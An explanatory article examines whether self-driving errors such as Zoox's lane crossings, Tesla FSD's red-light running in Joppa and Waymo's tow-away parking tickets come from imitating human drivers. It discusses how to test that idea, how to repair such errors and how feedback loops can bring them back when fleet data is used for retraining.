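On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped. By 5 December, Zoox had found 62 cases in which its vehicles had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction. None had led to a collision. The company recalled the software on 332 vehicles that month, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

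*Zoox issues software recall over lane crossings* (TechCrunch, 2025) reports that a Zoox spokesperson described some of the manoeuvres as common among human drivers but below the company's standards. For example, a vehicle might stop in the crosswalk at a red light to avoid blocking a junction, or turn wide after starting the turn late.

Most of the causes that Zoox listed in its filing suggest something other than copied behaviour, although the comparison with people makes it look copied. One cause was mislabeled double-parked vehicles. If the software mistakes a car waiting in a queue for a double-parked one, crossing the line to pass it is a sensible response to that mistake. Another was unexpected routing changes, which can leave a vehicle too little room to turn properly. A person who notices a turning too late makes the same wide turn, so a vehicle can resemble a human driver without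 having copied one.

The remaining cause, poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic, is the most likely to be a learned habit. But Zoox did not say whether its engineers had programmed that behaviour or trained it from demonstrations. It also did not report how many times its vehicles passed through junctions, so the 62 crossings could be a rare fault or the vehicles' usual behaviour in a rare condition.

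Zoox released an update on 7 November that fixed part of the problem, and a second on 19 December that addressed additional causes. It filed the recall three days later. The 62 crossings took place over 101 days, or about 0.6 a day. At that rate, there would be a 16 per cent chance of no crossings in three days even if the second update had done nothing. Zoox would need about five days without a crossing to show any improvement with 95 per cent confidence, and about seven weeks to show that the rate had fallen by nine-tenths. If the November update had already made crossings rarer, showing a further improvement would take longer. Zoox tested the second update before releasing it and said it would keep monitoring its vehicles, but the filing contains no results from the road after 19 December.

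### Red lights in Joppa, Maryland

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025, after reports that Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD) had run red lights and entered opposing lanes. The investigation covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's opening summary, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction against a red light.

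Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's transportation authority and police, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. It understood that Tesla had since taken action there, but the summary does not identify the cause of the problem or describe the repair.

The repetition suggests that something about the junction matters. If 1,000 junctions had the same fault and produced 20 reports between them, the chance that at least two reports came from the same junction would be only about 17 per cent. The repetition is not conclusive, though, because police attention could have made incidents in Joppa more likely to reach NHTSA.

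The signals there might be hard to match to lanes, the map might be wrong, or local drivers might often run the light, which a roadside count could test. A policy could also learn the error from law-abiding drivers. Where turning right on red is legal, the recordings show drivers stopping and then moving off while the light is still red, and a policy might extend this to going straight ahead. No published evidence favours any one of these explanations.

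In some incidents the car appears to have stopped completely before entering the junction. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports this as a sign that the car had recognised the light and then made the wrong decision. NHTSA does not draw that conclusion in its summary, which includes complaints that cars failed to detect or display the correct signal. A car could stop for a red light and then mistake a neighbouring lane's green light for its own.

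Tesla's logs could resolve some of this uncertainty. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (3 December 2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every relevant crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how the software perceived the signals, whether that perception was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the software planned to do. NHTSA also asked for the software and map versions in each incident, and for every related modification with its expected or actual effect.

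Full answers to NHTSA's 11 numbered requests would help rule out causes other than demonstrator error. None of the requests mentions training data, although Tesla could bring it up when answering the general question about causes. To find out whether the error came from demonstrators, NHTSA would also have to ask how many training clips show the violation under the same condition, and what happens when Tesla retrains without them.

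Tesla took months to assemble its answers to NHTSA. In January 2026, it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). In March, the agency gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its analyses and modifications, and the agency extended the deadline for the crash timelines to 17 April.

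As of 2 September 2026, PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina. By then NHTSA had upgraded a separate investigation of FSD's performance in poor visibility to an engineering analysis.

### Parking tickets in Austin

Waymo's robotaxis received 83 parking tickets and $9,325 in fines in Austin between 2024 and July 2026. City records obtained by the Wall Street Journal list 64 for parking in tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. These counts add up to 86, so some tickets may cover more than one violation.

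Waymo has not publicly explained why tow-away zones account for so many of its parking tickets. Its spokesperson said the company does not expect different treatment over tickets, and Carscoops reports that Waymo tries to park its cars in legal spaces when they are not in use. Sina's *无人驾驶出租车乱停车 Waymo在奥斯汀产生近万美元停车罚款* (2026) reports that the company reviews every ticket and contests those it considers wrong.

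Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, infers a system-level bug from the concentration of tickets. Shared software is a plausible cause, but repetition across the fleet cannot show what is wrong with it. Every car would be affected by a zone missing from the map, a setting that penalizes driving around the block too heavily, or a habit learned from people who stop illegally to pick up passengers. Imitation may have contributed, but there is no public evidence that it did.

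Tickets also depend on where officers patrol. If officers check tow-away zones more often than meters, they will write more tickets there even if the cars break both rules equally often. A useful comparison would be with ride-hailing drivers who stop on the same streets at the same times. If about three-quarters of their tickets were also for tow-away zones, the concentration would not be evidence of anything unusual in Waymo's software.

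San Francisco's figures are much larger but equally hard to interpret. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and 4,131 from January to 17 July 2026. The daily average rose from about 11 to 21. Without the number of cars or stops, nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars parked worse or there were more of them.

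### The strongest evidence so far

No publicly documented error in a deployed fleet meets all four conditions. The closest is the behaviour of Tesla's version 12 at stop signs. It came from a learned policy, unlike the programmed rolling stop that Tesla recalled in 2022. Tesla's executives also acknowledged that rolling stops dominated the data. But Tesla has not published a comparison of policies trained with and without the rolling stops.

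The table compares these cases with the TuckBox experiment, in which a robot learned to slide a box under a shelf even though only lifting it worked.

| Case | People do it in the same condition | Training data contain it | Other causes excluded | Shrinks after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, lane crossings | Yes, according to Zoox, but no rate given | Unknown | No, Zoox named several | Unknown |
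| Tesla, red lights in Joppa | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Waymo, tow-away zones | Plausible, but no matched count | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Tesla version 12, stop signs | Yes, according to Tesla | Yes, according to Tesla | No | Unpublished |
| TuckBox, sliding the box | Yes, by design | Yes, 80 of 120 demonstrations | Largely | Yes, failures fell from 100% to 12–16% |

TuckBox shows that the removal experiment is practical for one robot and 120 demonstrations. A car company would have to repeat the experiment with a far larger policy. But the company already retrains that policy for regular updates, so it could run a comparison alongside one.

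Speeding in school zones could become a better-documented case. The petition about Tesla's robotaxis still offers little evidence, since NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists only three links to video footage and no crashes. But outsiders could measure the speeds of human drivers and robotaxis in the same zone, with and without children nearby. If both slowed down only when children were visible, it would be more plausible that the robotaxis had copied human drivers. If the robotaxis never slowed down, they might have failed to recognise the zone.

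### Choosing a repair

The quickest repair is often to fix a single location, for example by correcting its map. Engineers can check the fix by driving through the same junction repeatedly, but the fix doesn't help other places with the same fault. If 1,000 junctions are equally affected and a company patches only the 20 that people have reported, 98 per cent of the errors remain.

Former Tesla labelers described a more laborious form of local repair to Reuters. Before Tesla presented its Cybercab at a film studio in October 2024, staff drove prototypes along the route every night for weeks, and labelers spent hundreds of hours annotating the curbs and road markings in the videos. The Utah labeling staff then doubled to about 300 in the six months before the Austin robotaxi launch, and worked mainly on that launch. One former employee said Tesla trained the cars extensively on particular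 maneuvers on particular streets. Former staff told Reuters such work would be impossible on a broad scale. Because the training was so specific, success on those streets is also weak evidence about other streets.

A coded rule applies wherever the car recognises the condition, and engineers can read it line by line. It doesn't change the policy's learned behaviour, but it can produce the examples engineers need to retrain the policy. Suppose the policy would always roll through the stop, and the rule makes the car stop fully in 99 of 100 passes. The logs will then contain 99 full stops, all in scenes where the policy would have rolled. Collecting examples this way takes much less work than searching two million human passes for 10,000 full stops.

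The benefit depends on what the company records. If the training set contains the actions the policy proposed instead of the actions the car took, all 100 examples will show a roll. Engineers should also test the retrained policy with the rule switched off before they consider removing the rule.

Retraining on new or corrected data changes the habit itself, and the correction can carry over to junctions that nobody has checked. But the same network handles every other situation, so retraining can change its behaviour there too. Two of the labelers told Reuters that each FSD update improved some driving behaviours and worsened others. Screens in the Utah office displayed the miles driven between interventions, and one former employee said the figure went up and down "like the stock market", without consistent improvement.

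Such regressions are to be expected when one network does all the driving. Even if an update had only a 2 per cent chance of worsening each of 100 independent conditions, the chance that it worsened at least one would be

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\text{ per cent}.$$

The figure on the screens is weaker evidence of regressions than the labelers' accounts of particular behaviours. If a typical reporting period contained 25 interventions, chance alone would move the count by about five in either direction. The figure would also change if the cars drove in harder places or the supervisors became more cautious. An update that removed ten interventions at roundabouts and added ten at stop signs would not change the figure. The labelers' accounts cannot show how often updates made something worse or by how much.

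Correcting an error too strongly can also be dangerous. A policy trained on many extra full stops might stop at yield signs, where the driver behind does not expect it. TechCrunch reported that Zoox recalled its software in March 2025 over unexpected hard braking, after NHTSA received two reports of motorcyclists rear-ending its vehicles. A policy that stopped too readily could cause the same kind of crash, although the Zoox recall had nothing to do with correcting a copied habit.

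Companies also have to decide which errors to repair first. Four former employees told Reuters that Tesla's managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project followed a video in which sunlight reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Another, on railroad crossings, followed news reports of cars that had failed to stop at them. This can be a good way to find dramatic failures, but a car rolling through an empty junction is unlikely to attract attention, because nothing dramatic happens and most people would do the same. Software that checks the fleet's drives against the written standard would find such errors even if nobody complained.

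To correct a rolling stop, a company can add a coded rule at once, retrain the policy using the resulting stops as training data, and keep the rule until the policy passes its tests without it. It should then repeat the tests for every other condition on its list, starting with those that look similar, such as yield signs and side-road stops.

### When the fleet's own driving becomes training data

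An error can return in a later round of training even after a successful repair. Once a policy is in control, the fleet's recordings include the policy's actions as well as people's, and the company may train the next version on both.

In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Taori and Hashimoto studied this problem for models whose outputs are recorded and later used as training data. Their experiments covered image classification, labelling people's roles in pictures, and text generation. They found that biases stayed more stable when a model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data.

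The same distinction matters for driving. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 human passes through the empty four-way stop, and the driver rolls through in 550 of them. The company trains a policy on the pool, adds 1,000 of the policy's own passes, and then repeats both steps.

| Share of rolls in the pool | Policy samples its actions | Policy takes the most likely action |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes only | 55% | 55% |
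| After one round | 55% | 78% |
| After two rounds | 55% | 85% |

If the policy takes the most likely action, it always rolls, so every pass it adds to the data is a roll. At the start, engineers could have made stopping the more common action by removing just over 100 of the 550 rolls. After two rounds, they would have to remove more than 2,100 of the 2,550 rolls.

Sampling the policy's actions keeps the share of rolls steady only if the company does not favour rolls when it selects the policy's passes for training. Suppose engineers have cleaned the human data so that 19 per cent of the passes are rolls. If impatient drivers press the accelerator during two of every three full stops, and the company discards those passes as failed drives, each roll is three times as likely as a full stop to enter the next training set.

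If the company trains each new version only on the latest selected passes, the odds of rolling triple every time:

$$\frac{7}{30}\;\rightarrow\;\frac{21}{30}\;\rightarrow\;\frac{63}{30}$$

The policy's rolling rate rises from 19 per cent to 41 per cent after one round and 68 per cent after two, nearly back to the drivers' original 70 per cent. If the company keeps the cleaned human data and adds an equally large batch of selected passes in each round, the rate rises more slowly, to 30 per cent and then 39 per cent.

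Research on generative models has since examined both ways of training. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that successive models, each trained on its predecessor's output, gradually lose the rare cases in the original data. This is a particular danger where the correct action is rare, as Tesla's figure suggests full stops are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that adding generated data to the original data avoided the collapse that occurred when generated data replaced the original.

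Keeping the original data protects a policy from drifting away from human behaviour, but this helps only if that behaviour was right. A company that keeps the data without cleaning it will also preserve the demonstrators' errors, such as rolling stops.

New human recordings can also undo a repair. Suppose the cleaned pool contains 70 rolls and 300 full stops, so a policy that takes the most likely action always stops. If the company then adds 1,000 unfiltered human passes with the usual 700 rolls, the pool will contain 770 rolls and 600 full stops, and the next version will always roll.

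To prevent this, the company has to apply the written standard to every new batch of data, whether a person or the policy was driving. When a driver overrides a correct stop, the company should treat the override as the driver's error and keep the stop. It should also record who or what controlled the car in each clip, including the policy version and any coded rule that changed the policy's action.

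Without those records, investigators may later misidentify the source of an error. In the pool of 3,000 passes, 550 rolls came from people and 2,000 from the policy. If investigators removed only the human rolls and retrained, 82 per cent of the remaining passes would still be rolls, and the new policy would roll every time. They could then conclude that the demonstrators were not the source, although the policy had learned the habit from them. Investigators therefore also have to remove the rolls that earlier versions of the policy produced.
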